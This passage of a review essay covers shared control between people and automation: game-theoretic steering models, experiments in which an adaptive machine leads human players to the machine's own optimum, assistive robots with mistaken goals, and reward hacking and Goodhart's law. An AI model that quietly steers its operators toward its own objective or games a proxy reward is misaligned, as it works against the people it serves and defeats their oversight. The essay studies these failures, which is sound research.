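In *Modelling Non Cooperative Human-Automation Interactions in a Haptic Shared Control Framework*, Ghasemi and Yeravdekar (2019) simulate the equivalent case for a steering wheel that the driver and automation both turn. Both detect the obstacle but choose different paths, and the weights on path-following influence how they negotiate authority under Nash and Stackelberg strategies. The driver is simulated, as in Na and Cole's four models.

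### Do real drivers steer this way?

Na and Cole (2021), in *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior*, measured how six drivers steered in a fixed-base simulator (one whose cabin doesn't move) while an automated controller intervened. When fitted to the measured wheel angles, the Nash strategy reproduced the trend of the drivers' steering, and did so better than the classic driver model.

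Na and Cole (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, made the comparison driver by driver, again using a simulator and six drivers. They fitted the Nash model's key parameters to each driver's steering and compared its remaining errors with those of a conventional optimal-control model. The Nash model was significantly better for three drivers, and the two models did equally well for the other three.

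These results moderately support the Nash model. It did no worse for any driver, but the data from half of them gave no reason to prefer it, and six people are too few to estimate how common either kind of driver is. A close fit also doesn't show how the drivers chose their steering angles. Someone who turns the wheel further whenever the car fails to respond could end up near the Nash angles without any idea of the automation's target path. Whether drivers understand the automation may not matter much for predicting how hard they will fight it. It matters more if the automation changes its behaviour, because a driver who understands the controller can adjust at once, while one who reacts to the car needs time.

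### Three experiments with a machine that learns

In Na and Cole's models, the automation's strategy is fixed in advance. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025), Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden tested what happens when a machine changes its strategy while people play against it.

Each of the three experiments had 20 participants, recruited online, and nobody took part in more than one. Each participant moved a cursor left or right with a mouse or on a touchscreen, which set a number *h*, while the machine set a number *m*. A rectangle on the screen showed the participant's current cost, and participants were told to keep it as small as possible. They never saw *m*. The program flipped left and right at random between trials so that participants could not memorise a good position.

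The two costs were

person: ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − ⅓*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

machine: ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

Chasnov and colleagues chose these numbers so that the game's possible solutions would lie at different points. The table lists each solution and its cost, calculated from the two formulas.

| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
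| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

**Changing the speed.** In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly moving *m* a little in the direction that lowered its own cost. With this cost function, each update moves *m* part of the way towards *h*. Each participant did two 40-second trials at each of seven speeds. At zero speed, the machine held *m* at −0.2, and the participant's best response was also *h* = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. At full speed, *m* matched *h* immediately, so the participant's cost was 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium.

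People's choices moved from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine became faster. At the slowest setting they differed significantly from the Stackelberg equilibrium but not from the Nash equilibrium, and at the fastest setting the reverse was true. The slowest setting, zero speed, tests only whether people find their own half of the Nash equilibrium, because the machine plays its half by design. The intermediate speeds are more informative because at any speed above zero, *m* eventually catches up with a steady *h*, so a patient participant could find the better outcome even against a slow machine. Presumably people judge a movement by what happens soon afterwards, before a slow machine has responded.

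A follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. It tested versions in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers, with 30 people per version. When the machine adapted faster, the outcome again moved from Nash towards Stackelberg, which lowered the participants' costs and left the machine's roughly unchanged. In one version, participants also saw a small map of what their cost would be at nearby cursor positions if the machine stayed where it was, and the outcome moved back towards Nash. The map was accurate at each instant but left out the machine's response, so following it led people to a worse outcome than trial and error with a single cost value.

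**Modelling the person.** In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule of the form *m* = *Lh* + a constant, instead of following the slope of its cost from moment to moment. The rule fixed its response to every cursor position for the length of a trial. After each pair of trials, which differed only in the constant, the machine estimated how strongly the person's choice varied with its own and adopted the best rule for a person who reacted that way. The person then reacted to the new rule. After ten rounds, both were near a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each side correctly expects how the other will react and does its best given that expectation. The change from the Stackelberg equilibrium was statistically significant in the slopes of the rules, but not in the actions. The change favoured the participants and left the machine with a higher cost than before.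 Although the machine's model of the person was accurate, its cost rose because it treated the person's reaction as fixed when its own rule was shaping that reaction.

**Choosing the rule by its result.** The third experiment corrected this. The machine again used rules of the form *m* = *Lh*, but it compared its own cost under two slightly different slopes and shifted *L* in the direction that lowered the cost. It needed no estimate of the participant's cost function, which other methods try to infer from the operator's behaviour. The best response to such a rule is

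*h* = (22*L* − 10) ÷ (35*L*² − 50*L* + 75)

At *L* = 1 this gives 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium again. As *L* falls, the person's best position moves towards zero, reaching it at *L* = 5/11. The machine's number is then zero as well, so a person searching for the smallest rectangle finds it at the machine's optimum. With that slope, moving the cursor slightly to the left still lowers the person's cost directly, but it also moves *m* to the left, which raises the cost by the same amount.

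Over ten rounds, people moved significantly from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum. The machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible value, although its final slopes differed from the theoretical 5/11. With only 20 people, finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than demonstrating a match, but the same work includes further versions with other starting points and machine optima. Participants responded well to the costs they saw, which the machine had arranged.

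The operators' loss was modest in this game. Their cost at the machine's optimum is 0.096, 20 per cent more than at the Stackelberg equilibrium but a third less than at the Nash equilibrium. They would have done worse against a machine that kept its action fixed.

### When the operator has been moved

Measuring only opposition at the controls would miss all of this. If *h* and *m* were two pushes along one line, the two conflict measures that Varga and colleagues use would both be zero at the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria, because the pushes are equal and in the same direction. At the machine's optimum there would be no pushes at all. The highest effort mismatch in the table, 0.75, occurs at the participant's optimum, where the machine does most of the work, so the measures would flag the outcome that is best for the person.

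Low conflict is thus poor evidence that the operator and the automation share an objective. In the point-mass model, opposition fades when the automation's reference moves to the person's, but the conflict scores would fall in the same way if the person's reference moved to the automation's. The one-move game shows a small version of this effect. When an operator learns how the automation responds and begins to lead, the operator pushes less, the automation resists less, and the position moves 0.2 towards the automation's target. A driver who has stopped fighting a lane-keeping assistant might be satisfied with its path, or might have found that resisting it isn't worth the effort.

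Stopping the machine from responding to the participant can show whether the participant shares its objective. At the machine's optimum, *m* is zero. If the machine kept *m* at zero whatever the participant did, someone who shared its objective would keep *h* at zero, while someone with the participant's cost function would do best by moving *h* to about −0.13. In a car, the nearest equivalent would be to switch the assistant off for part of a familiar route and see whether the driver's path changes. Habit could keep the driver on the same path at first, so in a short trial a changed path would be clearer evidence than an unchanged one.

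The same methods can also serve the operator. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum in a Repeated Human-Machine Interaction Game* (2025) uses a similar online game, in which each side controls one or two numbers, with a learning rule that leads to the person's optimum. In both games, participants try to keep a shape on the screen small, so they can't tell from their instructions whether the machine is serving them.

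### From a cursor to a steering wheel

Some parts of this apply to vehicles and robots more than others. The size of the game seems to be a minor obstacle. Isa and colleagues found the shift from Nash to Stackelberg with two inputs for each player, and Isa (2024) reports it in a simulation with 64 inputs for one player and 128 for the other. However, an algorithm plays the human in that simulation, so the result shows that the mathematics scales to larger games, but people might not behave the same way in them.

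In a physical task, a person's costs depend on effort and movement rather than a formula on a screen. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* tested a game-based controller with ten people on a tracking task. Participants spent one minute tracking actively and one minute being passive, in either order, while the controller estimated how much weight each person put on position errors. The estimate rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when people were active and dropped quickly when they were passive. The person and controller settled into stable behaviour, which the paper calls "apparent Nash equilibria". The word "apparent" is appropriate because the controller interprets people's movements through a model that assumes they are playing the game. The result suggests that such a controller can adapt to changes in a person's involvement, but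 the experiment did not test whether it could move a person's choices towards its own objective.

Time is a larger obstacle to applying the third Chasnov experiment to driving. The machine needed 20 trials of 20 seconds to find its rule, during which it could observe the person's settled response to each slope. A car at 20 metres per second covers 8 kilometres in that time, and the pedestrian in Na and Cole's scenario leaves a few seconds at most. The cursor game also has no momentum. Its cost depends only on the current *h* and *m*, and a participant can sweep across the whole range to see what happens, whereas a driver cannot try out steering angles in traffic. An assistant that adapts over months of commuting has the necessary repetition, so gradual influence on everyday habits, such as lane position, is more plausible than leading a driver towards the automation's choice in an emergency.

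The cursor games also differ from haptic shared control in what the operator can perceive. Participants in the games saw their own cost but not the machine's action, whereas a driver may notice a change in how the automation's torque responds. Input-mixing shared control is therefore closer to the games.

Designers of vehicle controllers can also decide who leads. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) describes an earlier lane-change controller in which the driver leads and the automation follows the driver's intended path to reduce steering effort. Because the automation has no separate target, this controller avoids the drift towards the automation's target that occurs in Na and Cole's Stackelberg model, where the driver leads but the automation keeps its own path. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) uses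 a differential game that includes the individual driver's control preferences to manage the period when an automated car hands back control and both sides apply torque to the wheel. When the automation leads, it has to calculate the driver's best response within its own optimisation. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, notes that this lets a robot account for its influence on the person but makes the problem harder to solve.

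All these calculations need a description of the driver, and a fixed cost function may be the wrong kind. The experimenters in the cursor game give each participant one cost function for the whole session, but a driver who hears a siren halfway through a lane change may switch to a new target path within a second. An equilibrium calculated for the old path would then make the automation push the wrong way. The 2025 lane-changing study instead models the driver as switching at random between modes of behaviour. Its controller is designed to keep disturbances from growing as they pass along a line of vehicles, whatever the driver does within that model.

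## How automation comes to have a different objective from its operator

Game-theoretic models take the automation's cost function as given and calculate how hard each side will push. An engineer can write that cost function by hand, or a learning algorithm can estimate it from the operator's behaviour. Both methods can produce an objective that the operator doesn't share, even when the designers only meant to help. Much of the evidence comes from assistive robot arms, which help an operator reach and grasp things. Roboticists often call this kind of shared control "shared autonomy".

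### A missing term for the sense of control

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, gave 24 people a joystick to guide a robot arm to objects on a table. The automation's cost function measured only the distance from the gripper to a position just in front of the object, so its command always pointed at that position. The joystick set the arm's speed, and the arm's direction was a weighted average of the joystick's and the automation's commands. In the first part of the study, the experimenters set the automation's weight to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent without telling participants which. Participants then rated their sense of agency, the experience of causing events through one's own actions, by scoring four statements on a five-point scale, including one about whether they felt they were controlling the arm.

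Ratings of the sense of agency fell as the robot's share of control rose, while the gripper's path became shorter. Across 120 grasps, sense of agency and path length had a correlation of 0.52. Most of the drop in ratings came between robot shares of 25 and 75 per cent. Ratings did not differ significantly between 0 and 25 per cent, or between 75 and 100 per cent. Some grasps with a high robot share combined a nearly ideal path with ratings above neutral, so a loss of agency is not inevitable.

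The automation had the right object and its correct position throughout, so better information would not have changed its command. Its cost function had no term for how much control the operator felt. The trade-off between felt control and performance is partly a result of how performance was measured. Path length is close to what the automation was already minimising, so a robot that follows its own straight line will score well.

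It is less clear how much people mind. In the second part of the study, participants set the robot's share themselves with a dial. The average share was close to half in about 54 per cent of the 192 trials and close to full automation in 20 per cent, and participants chose no assistance in only 5 per cent. The dial started at half, and participants did not change it during the task in two-thirds of the trials, so the starting value may explain much of this pattern.

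Collier and colleagues caution that people with disabilities may experience agency differently from their participants. In an earlier three-week study they cite, people with spinal cord injuries were on average more satisfied with manual control than with full automation, although full automation took significantly less effort.

A robot cannot survey its operator while it works, so Collier and colleagues suggest monitoring the angle between the operator's command and the arm's actual motion. Ratings tended to be lower when this angle was large. Penalizing the angle would supply part of the missing term, but the angle also shrinks when operators learn to command whatever the robot was already going to do. The participants who settled at the machine's optimum in the cursor game show that people can adapt this way.

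### References that are easy to measure

A steering controller needs a target position for the car. The lane centre is convenient because a camera can find the lane markings and the midpoint between them is simple to calculate. The position a driver wants also depends on parked cars, oncoming lorries and the next bend, and nothing on the road marks it. The controller's target can therefore differ from the driver's, as in the earlier example of the cyclist.

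A robot arm can also aim for a different point from its operator. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistive arm with a camera on its wrist. Software groups the points the camera detects into one cluster per object and treats the centre of each cluster as a possible target for the operator. The centre is easy to calculate, but an operator reaching for a mug may want the handle.

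Designers also choose cost functions partly for ease of calculation. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) used a function that assigns the same cost to every moment far from the target, then reduces it steadily to zero over the last stretch. This simple form let their system recalculate its assistance 50 times a second. They present it as a baseline and note that a version that included collision avoidance might perform better.

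### Inferring the operator's goal from a list

Javdani and colleagues built a system that helps an operator steer a robot arm towards one of several listed objects, without the operator specifying which. Earlier systems predicted a single goal and assisted only once confidence in that prediction was high enough. When participants guided a fork towards bites of food, such a system assisted for only 31 per cent of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to start assisting.

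Javdani and colleagues' system can help sooner because it works with the probabilities of all the goals. At each time step it first updates the probability of every goal by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*V* − *Q*)

Here *V* is the lowest cost at which the operator could still reach that goal. *Q* is the cost if the operator makes the input just observed and then continues as well as possible. If the input is ideal for the goal, *V* and *Q* are equal and the factor is 1. If it adds one unit of cost, the factor is about 0.37. The system then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It uses only the operator's inputs as evidence, because including the robot's own movements would keep raising the probabilities of goals already rated likely.

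The system then chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost. For each movement the robot could make, it calculates the cost of finishing the task for each goal and averages these costs, weighting them by the goals' probabilities. If several bites of food lie close together, moving the fork towards them makes progress whichever one the operator wants.

People reached their goals faster and used the joystick less with this system than with the earlier kind. They also preferred it for feeding, but their preference was not significant for a simpler grasping task. These results depend on the operator's goal being on the list. Javdani and colleagues also assume that the goal never changes and that the operator acts without taking the assistance into account.

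### What the operator cannot make the robot do

*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) examines what happens when such assumptions fail. It treats the assistance as part of the machine the operator has to control, and works out how that machine responds to the operator's inputs.

One problem is that confidence in a goal accumulates without limit. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule adds each new piece of evidence to a running total, much like the integral action of a steering controller. Suppose the possible goals include a cup and a bowl, and each input towards the cup doubles the odds in its favour. After 50 such inputs the odds are about 10¹⁵ to 1. If the operator then decides on the bowl, it takes 50 equally clear inputs towards the bowl just to make the odds even, and this number grows in proportion to the inputs already made towards the cup.

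Aronson and Short propose multiplying the running total by a number slightly below 1 before each update, so that old evidence fades. With a factor of 0.9, the odds for the cup level off at about 1,000 to 1, and seven clear inputs then make the bowl the more likely goal, no matter how long the operator had been heading for the cup. However, confidence also fades when the operator pauses. Aronson and Short leave testing this change to future user studies.

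A goal missing from the list causes a different problem, which they analyse with a robot moving through free space. For a robot at position *x*, the value of a move *a* towards a goal at *g* is (*g* − *x*)·*a*, which is largest when the move points straight at the goal. Averaging this value over all the goals gives

(*s* − *x*)·*a*

where *s* is the average position of the goals, weighted by their probabilities. The best move therefore always points at *s*, which Aronson and Short call the set point. The operator's inputs can change the probabilities and so move the set point, but it always stays within the region spanned by the listed goals. With two goals, that region is the straight line between them. With three, it is normally a triangle. A robot that starts outside the region moves into it whatever the operator does.

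Suppose the cup is at (−20, 0) and the bowl at (20, 0), in centimetres, and the operator wants a spoon at (0, 15) that is not on the list. The gripper starts at (0, 30). If the cup and the bowl are equally probable, the set point is (0, 0), so the gripper moves straight down, passes over the spoon and continues to the line between the cup and the bowl. If the operator's inputs raise the cup's probability to 90 per cent, the set point moves to (−16, 0), which is still on that line. When the gripper is over the spoon, any input the operator gives will move it away from the spoon and at least 0.6 centimetres closer to the line for each centimetre it travels. Once the gripper is on the line, the operator can stop it at the midpoint by keeping the probabilities equal, but no input will bring it back to the spoon, 15 centimetres away.

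In this model, the operator's inputs affect only the probabilities. In the system that Javdani and colleagues built, the joystick command also moves the arm directly, so an operator could hold the gripper over the spoon by pushing away from the line as fast as the assistance pulls towards it. This opposition would last, as it does in the point-mass model. Pushing straight up from the spoon is improbable, and equally so, whether the goal is the cup or the bowl, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged. Bayes' rule only compares the goals with each other, and the rescaling removes any sign that neither fits.

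The exact set point also depends on the free-space model's formula. With Javdani and colleagues' cost function, a distant goal pulls as strongly as a nearer one, so the gripper could come to rest somewhere else, but each pull would still be towards a listed object. Aronson and Short also prove, more generally, that the assistance never selects a move if another is at least as good for every listed goal and better for one. An operator who wants to back away from everything on the table cannot get that movement from the assistance.

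### An experiment with a missing goal

Belsare and colleagues had 18 people use a robot gripper to reach between two objects to a target behind them. In one version of the assistance, the list of possible goals contained only the two front objects and not the target. This version made the task slower and more effortful than using the joystick alone. Average frustration on a seven-point scale was 5.3 with this assistance and 1.6 with the joystick alone, and nobody preferred this version. One participant complained that the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop" as it switched between the two listed objects.

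The way the system calculates its confidence in each goal helps to explain the result:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × nearness

Agreement ranges from −1, when the operator pushes directly away from an object, to 1, when the operator pushes directly towards it. Nearness approaches 1 as the gripper reaches the object. The robot's share of control rises, to a maximum of 80 per cent, with its confidence in the leading goal. The target was close to the two listed objects, so the robot's confidence in one of them stayed high while the operator was aiming past both.

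The weights also determine how an operator can resist assistance. If the operator pushes directly away from a nearby object, confidence in that object is at most 0.4. If the operator lets go of the joystick, it can be as high as 0.7, because agreement is then zero. Belsare and colleagues intended this, so that operators could hand over control by giving no input, but someone who lets go in frustration gets more of the unwanted help. With the two weights swapped, letting go would leave confidence at no more than 0.3, and operators who relied on the robot to finish a movement would get less assistance. Belsare and colleagues chose their weights after a small pilot study, to balance assistance with the operator's ability to correct it.

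The version that used the wrist camera to build its own list reduced frustration to 2.1. The conflict in this task came mostly from a gap in perception, since it largely disappeared once the system had the missing object's position. A camera would not help an operator who wants to rest the gripper over an empty part of the table. The list can only contain objects, so the automation could not represent that goal even with complete information about the table.

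Assistance worked well in a task where the system had the correct positions of all the objects, and participants used the joystick much less than they did without it. Even so, three of the 18 preferred the plain joystick in every task. Belsare and colleagues interpret this as a strong preference for staying in control, which fits what Collier and colleagues found.

### A hand-written reward

Many learning systems use a reward instead of a cost function. A reward is a score that the system learns to maximize. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) gives the full reward for its assistance system, BRACE. BRACE blends the operator's command with an automated expert's, and a neural network sets the expert's share, γ, between 0 and 1. The network learned by trial and error with simulated operators.

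The reward at each time step is the sum of six terms. The table lists each term, what it appears to stand for and a situation in which it would mislead. In the table, *p* is the highest probability the system assigns to any goal.

| Term | What it stands for | When it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| −10 for a collision | Safety | The operator wants to push a light object aside |
| +2.5 × γ × *p* near the predicted target | Help with the final approach | The predicted target is the wrong one |
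| −1.5 × γ far from targets | No help before the goal is clear | The goal is obvious and the long reach is the tiring part |
| +3 × *p* × reduction in distance to the goal | Getting the task done | The operator wants to pause or take a longer way round |
| −1.5 × γ² | The operator's control | The two commands agree, so a large γ changes nothing |
| +2 × log of the true goal's probability | Recognising what the operator wants | The operator wants something that is not on the list |

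Near a predicted target, the sum of the bonus for assistance and the penalty on γ² is highest when γ is about 0.83 × *p*. If the system gives its leading goal a probability of 90 per cent, the best share for the expert under these two terms is 75 per cent, even if that goal is wrong. The last term discourages such mistakes during training, when the program is given the true goal. If the system gives the true goal a probability of only 10 per cent, the term subtracts 4.6 points per step. But it can only correct confusion between goals on the list.

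The penalty on γ² is a poor measure of how much control an operator feels. If the operator and the expert command the same movement, setting γ to 1 does not change the motion but still incurs a penalty of 1.5 points. If they command opposite movements, a γ of 0.3 cancels a large part of the operator's command, yet the penalty is only 0.14 points. The angle that Collier and colleagues propose would distinguish these cases better because it compares the operator's command with what the arm does. But BRACE was trained with simulated operators, which have no sense of agency to report, so the penalty had to be based on something a program could calculate.

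The penalty for helping far from a target also conflicts with evidence from the feeding experiment. Participants told Javdani and colleagues that the early assistance, which turned the fork and brought it close to all the bites, was the most helpful because that part took the longest. Early help is probably more welcome when the possible goals lie close together than when they lie in different directions. BRACE's penalty depends only on distance, so it is the same in both cases, although the network can still learn to help early if other terms outweigh the penalty.

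The size of a weight means little without the units of its term, and the published definition of the terms gives none. At full confidence, a collision cancels 3.3 units of progress. If one unit were the length of a typical path, the robot would have to complete more than three tasks to make up for one collision, but if it were one pixel on a screen, a few pixels of progress would be enough. Farhadi and colleagues tuned the weights by random search, which finds values that make training work well but does not measure how operators would weigh a collision against a delay. They note that adapting BRACE to a new task would mainly mean setting one weight for safety and another for the operator's control.

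In a test with 12 people moving a cursor to targets past obstacles, BRACE raised the success rate from 72 to 98 per cent and cut the average time from 8.4 to 3.3 seconds. Participants gave it the best overall ratings, although a few preferred no assistance. The reward therefore served people well when they wanted to reach a target quickly. Farhadi and colleagues also removed terms from the reward one at a time and found that the full version led to the highest cumulative reward. This is evidence that the terms help training, but not that the reward matches what operators want.

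The same problem of implied trade-offs arises in automated driving. Suppose a reward gives one point for every metre travelled and subtracts 1,000 for each crash. A car that crashes every two kilometres then scores better than one that stays parked, a trade-off no designer would knowingly choose. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a collaboration between Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, examined reward design in this field, drawing on published driving research. Designers still use hand-written sums of weighted terms, as in BRACE.

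### Learning from corrections that the model cannot explain

Designers can avoid choosing the weights by letting the automation learn them from the operator. The operator demonstrates a task or corrects the robot as it works, and the program adjusts the weights to fit. But it can only adjust weights for features that the designers included, such as the gripper's distance from the table. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the operator cares about a feature they left out.

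In one of their examples, a robot arm carries a coffee mug and its cost function has an adjustable weight for distance from the table. A person pushes on the arm to keep the mug upright, but the cost function has no feature for tilt. The push also happens to change the arm's height. A standard learning rule changes each weight in proportion to how much the push changed the corresponding feature:

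new weight = old weight − step size × change in the feature

The rule therefore treats the change in height as a preference about height. In the example, the person's corrections made the robot's objective worse by teaching it a false weight, and its path began to oscillate.

Many earlier methods kept a probability for every possible set of weights, so that the robot could allow for uncertainty. Bobu and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if none of the possibilities is right, because the probabilities only show which one fits best. Their solution is to estimate how well any of them explains the person's input. For corrections, they compare the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

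confidence = *k* ÷ (2λ × (size of push² − size of smallest push²))

Here *k* is the number of directions the person can push in, and λ is a fixed weight on effort. Suppose the arm moves in two directions, λ is 1, and height is the only feature. A push of 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways is almost as efficient as pushing straight down, and gives a confidence of 25. A push of 1 unit down and 5 sideways gives a confidence of 0.04, which suggests that the person wanted something other than a change in height. When confidence is low, the robot changes its weights little or not at all.

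The robot avoids drawing the wrong conclusion, but it still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright, so the person has to correct the tilt again next time. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a robot with many features can find some explanation for almost any single push, and may then mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise in the person's movements. It would need many more corrections to detect the mismatch.

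Later systems have reduced some of these problems without adopting this check. Belsare and colleagues use a wrist camera to find objects that a fixed list would miss. BRACE still compares only the goals on its list, and its parameter for how closely operators follow an ideal path is fixed at 10. Suppose an operator pushes 60 degrees away from one goal and 90 degrees away from another at the same distance. The input fits neither goal well, but before any smoothing, BRACE's formula makes the first about 39 times as likely as the second. If the system estimated the parameter from the operator's inputs, as Bobu and colleagues propose, a run of such inputs would lower its confidence in both goals.

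## How optimising a proxy harder can make the result worse

An automated controller with a slightly wrong objective can still help its operator if it doesn't pursue that objective too far. An invented example shows when it stops helping. A driver aims at the correct line but wanders around it with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.3 metres. The controller holds its line without error, but that line is 0.2 metres to one side of the correct one. The car's position is a weighted average of the driver's position and the controller's, where the controller's weight, *w*, is its authority, from 0 to 1.

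The mean squared error (the average of the squared distance) from the driver's line is

(0.2*w*)² + (0.3(1 − *w*))²

The first term comes from the automation's offset and the second from the driver's wandering. The mean squared error measured from the automation's own line is 0.13(1 − *w*)².

| Automation's authority *w* | Error from the driver's line (m²) | Error from the automation's line (m²) |
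|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.69 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| 0.85 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0 |

Up to an authority of about 0.69, both errors fall, because the automation steadies the driver more than it misplaces the car. Beyond that, little wandering is left to remove and the offset keeps growing. An engineer who could measure only the error in the last column would see improvement all the way to full authority.

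Even with the automation at full authority, the car in this example does better than it would with the driver alone. But if the automation's line is 0.4 metres off, the best authority is 0.36, and above 0.72 the driver would do better without help.

The example assumes that the driver doesn't correct for the offset. At an authority of 0.69, a driver who noticed the offset could cancel it on average by aiming 0.45 metres to the other side of the right line, but the driver and controller would then keep opposing each other, as in the point-mass model. At an authority of 0.9 the driver would have to aim 1.8 metres to the other side, and at full authority the driver's aim would have no effect.

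### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four failures that Goodhart's law covers: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant occurs because anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Suppose an engineer tries 20 settings of a steering assistant on one short drive each and keeps the one with the smallest lane error. The winner is probably a good setting that also had a lucky drive. If true quality and luck vary equally and both follow normal distributions, on average only half of the winner's measured advantage is real. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to correct, since Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a high score.

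In the extremal variant, optimisation takes the system into conditions where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. On ordinary drives, less steering movement usually means a more comfortable ride, but a controller that kept reducing it would eventually cut corners and drive over potholes. The authority example is closest to this variant. When the car is far from both lines, moving towards one also brings it closer to the other, but once it is between them, the same movement takes it further from the other.

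In the causal variant, a proxy correlates with the goal without influencing it. Drivers who like the assistant's path tend to apply little torque because they have no reason to resist. Engineers could also lower driver torque by making the power steering do more of the work. Drivers would disagree with the path as much as before, but resisting it would take less effort.

Adversarial failures involve someone whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. Some cars measure torque on the steering wheel to check that the driver is holding it, and a driver who wants to read messages can pass the check by hanging a weight on the rim.

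A controller with fixed gains can produce some of these failures by itself. Causal failure needs only an action that changes the proxy without affecting the goal. Extremal failure needs a controller with enough authority to take the car into unusual conditions. Regressional failure requires a choice among results, so it occurs when an engineer or a learning algorithm tunes the controller. Automation can be the adversary in an adversarial failure only if it learns or searches, as the machine did when it found a rule that led cursor-game players to its own optimum. If the controller is fixed, the adversary is a person. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, judged its models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the trends it measured might break down for stronger ones.

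*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that its regressional category doesn't resemble what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection has some force here, because in the example of the 20 settings, the chosen setting is worse than it looked but still better than average. The driver is therefore no worse off, although the engineer is disappointed.

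### Which proxies can be hacked

Reward hacking is the usual name for cases in which a system scores well on a proxy reward and badly on the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible at all. A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation, and *J* is the total reward that the policy can expect. A true reward (t) and a proxy (p) are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

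*J*ₜ(π) < *J*ₜ(π′) and *J*ₚ(π) > *J*ₚ(π′)

In other words, some change of policy improves the proxy and worsens the true result.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because switching from one choice of rooms to another never raises the robot's reward while lowering the value to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. In this setting, the reward can safely leave out rooms as long as their combined value to the owner is no more than that of any single room it counts.

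Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains every small variation of some policy, including random mixtures of actions. On such a set, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. This is because *J* is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums use different weights, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because that set still contains these small variations.

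For a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, useful unhackable proxies always exist. The authority example shows why a short list is safer, although steering is continuous and the theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions. Suppose an assistant has two settings, with an authority of 0 and 0.5. The second gives a smaller error whether measured from the driver's line or the automation's, so the pair is unhackable. Adding a third setting, with full authority, makes the set hackable. A continuous dial from 0 to 0.69 would also be safe, since both errors fall as authority increases over that range. But a designer would need to know the driver's error and the automation's offset to set the limit at 0.69.

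A proxy can also be hackable without being hacked, because training may never find the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments that optimised deliberately imperfect proxies in nine settings and produced hacking in five. They concede that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, because it also counts a proxy as hackable when its only fault is giving an excellent policy a low score.

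*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, which starts from a base policy under which proxy and true reward are correlated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it formally: hacking occurs if the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. With the unassisted driver as the base, the two squared distances in the authority example have a correlation of about 0.73. Full authority gives an error of 0.04 against the driver's 0.09, so it no longer counts as hacking. With an offset of 0.4 metres, the correlation is still positive, at 0.47, but full authority gives an error of 0.16 and does count as hacking. The narrower definition therefore covers an assistant that is worse than none, but not the loss in the original example as authority rises from 0.69 to 1, where the assistant is still better than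 none but worse than it could have been.

### Why omitted features suffer

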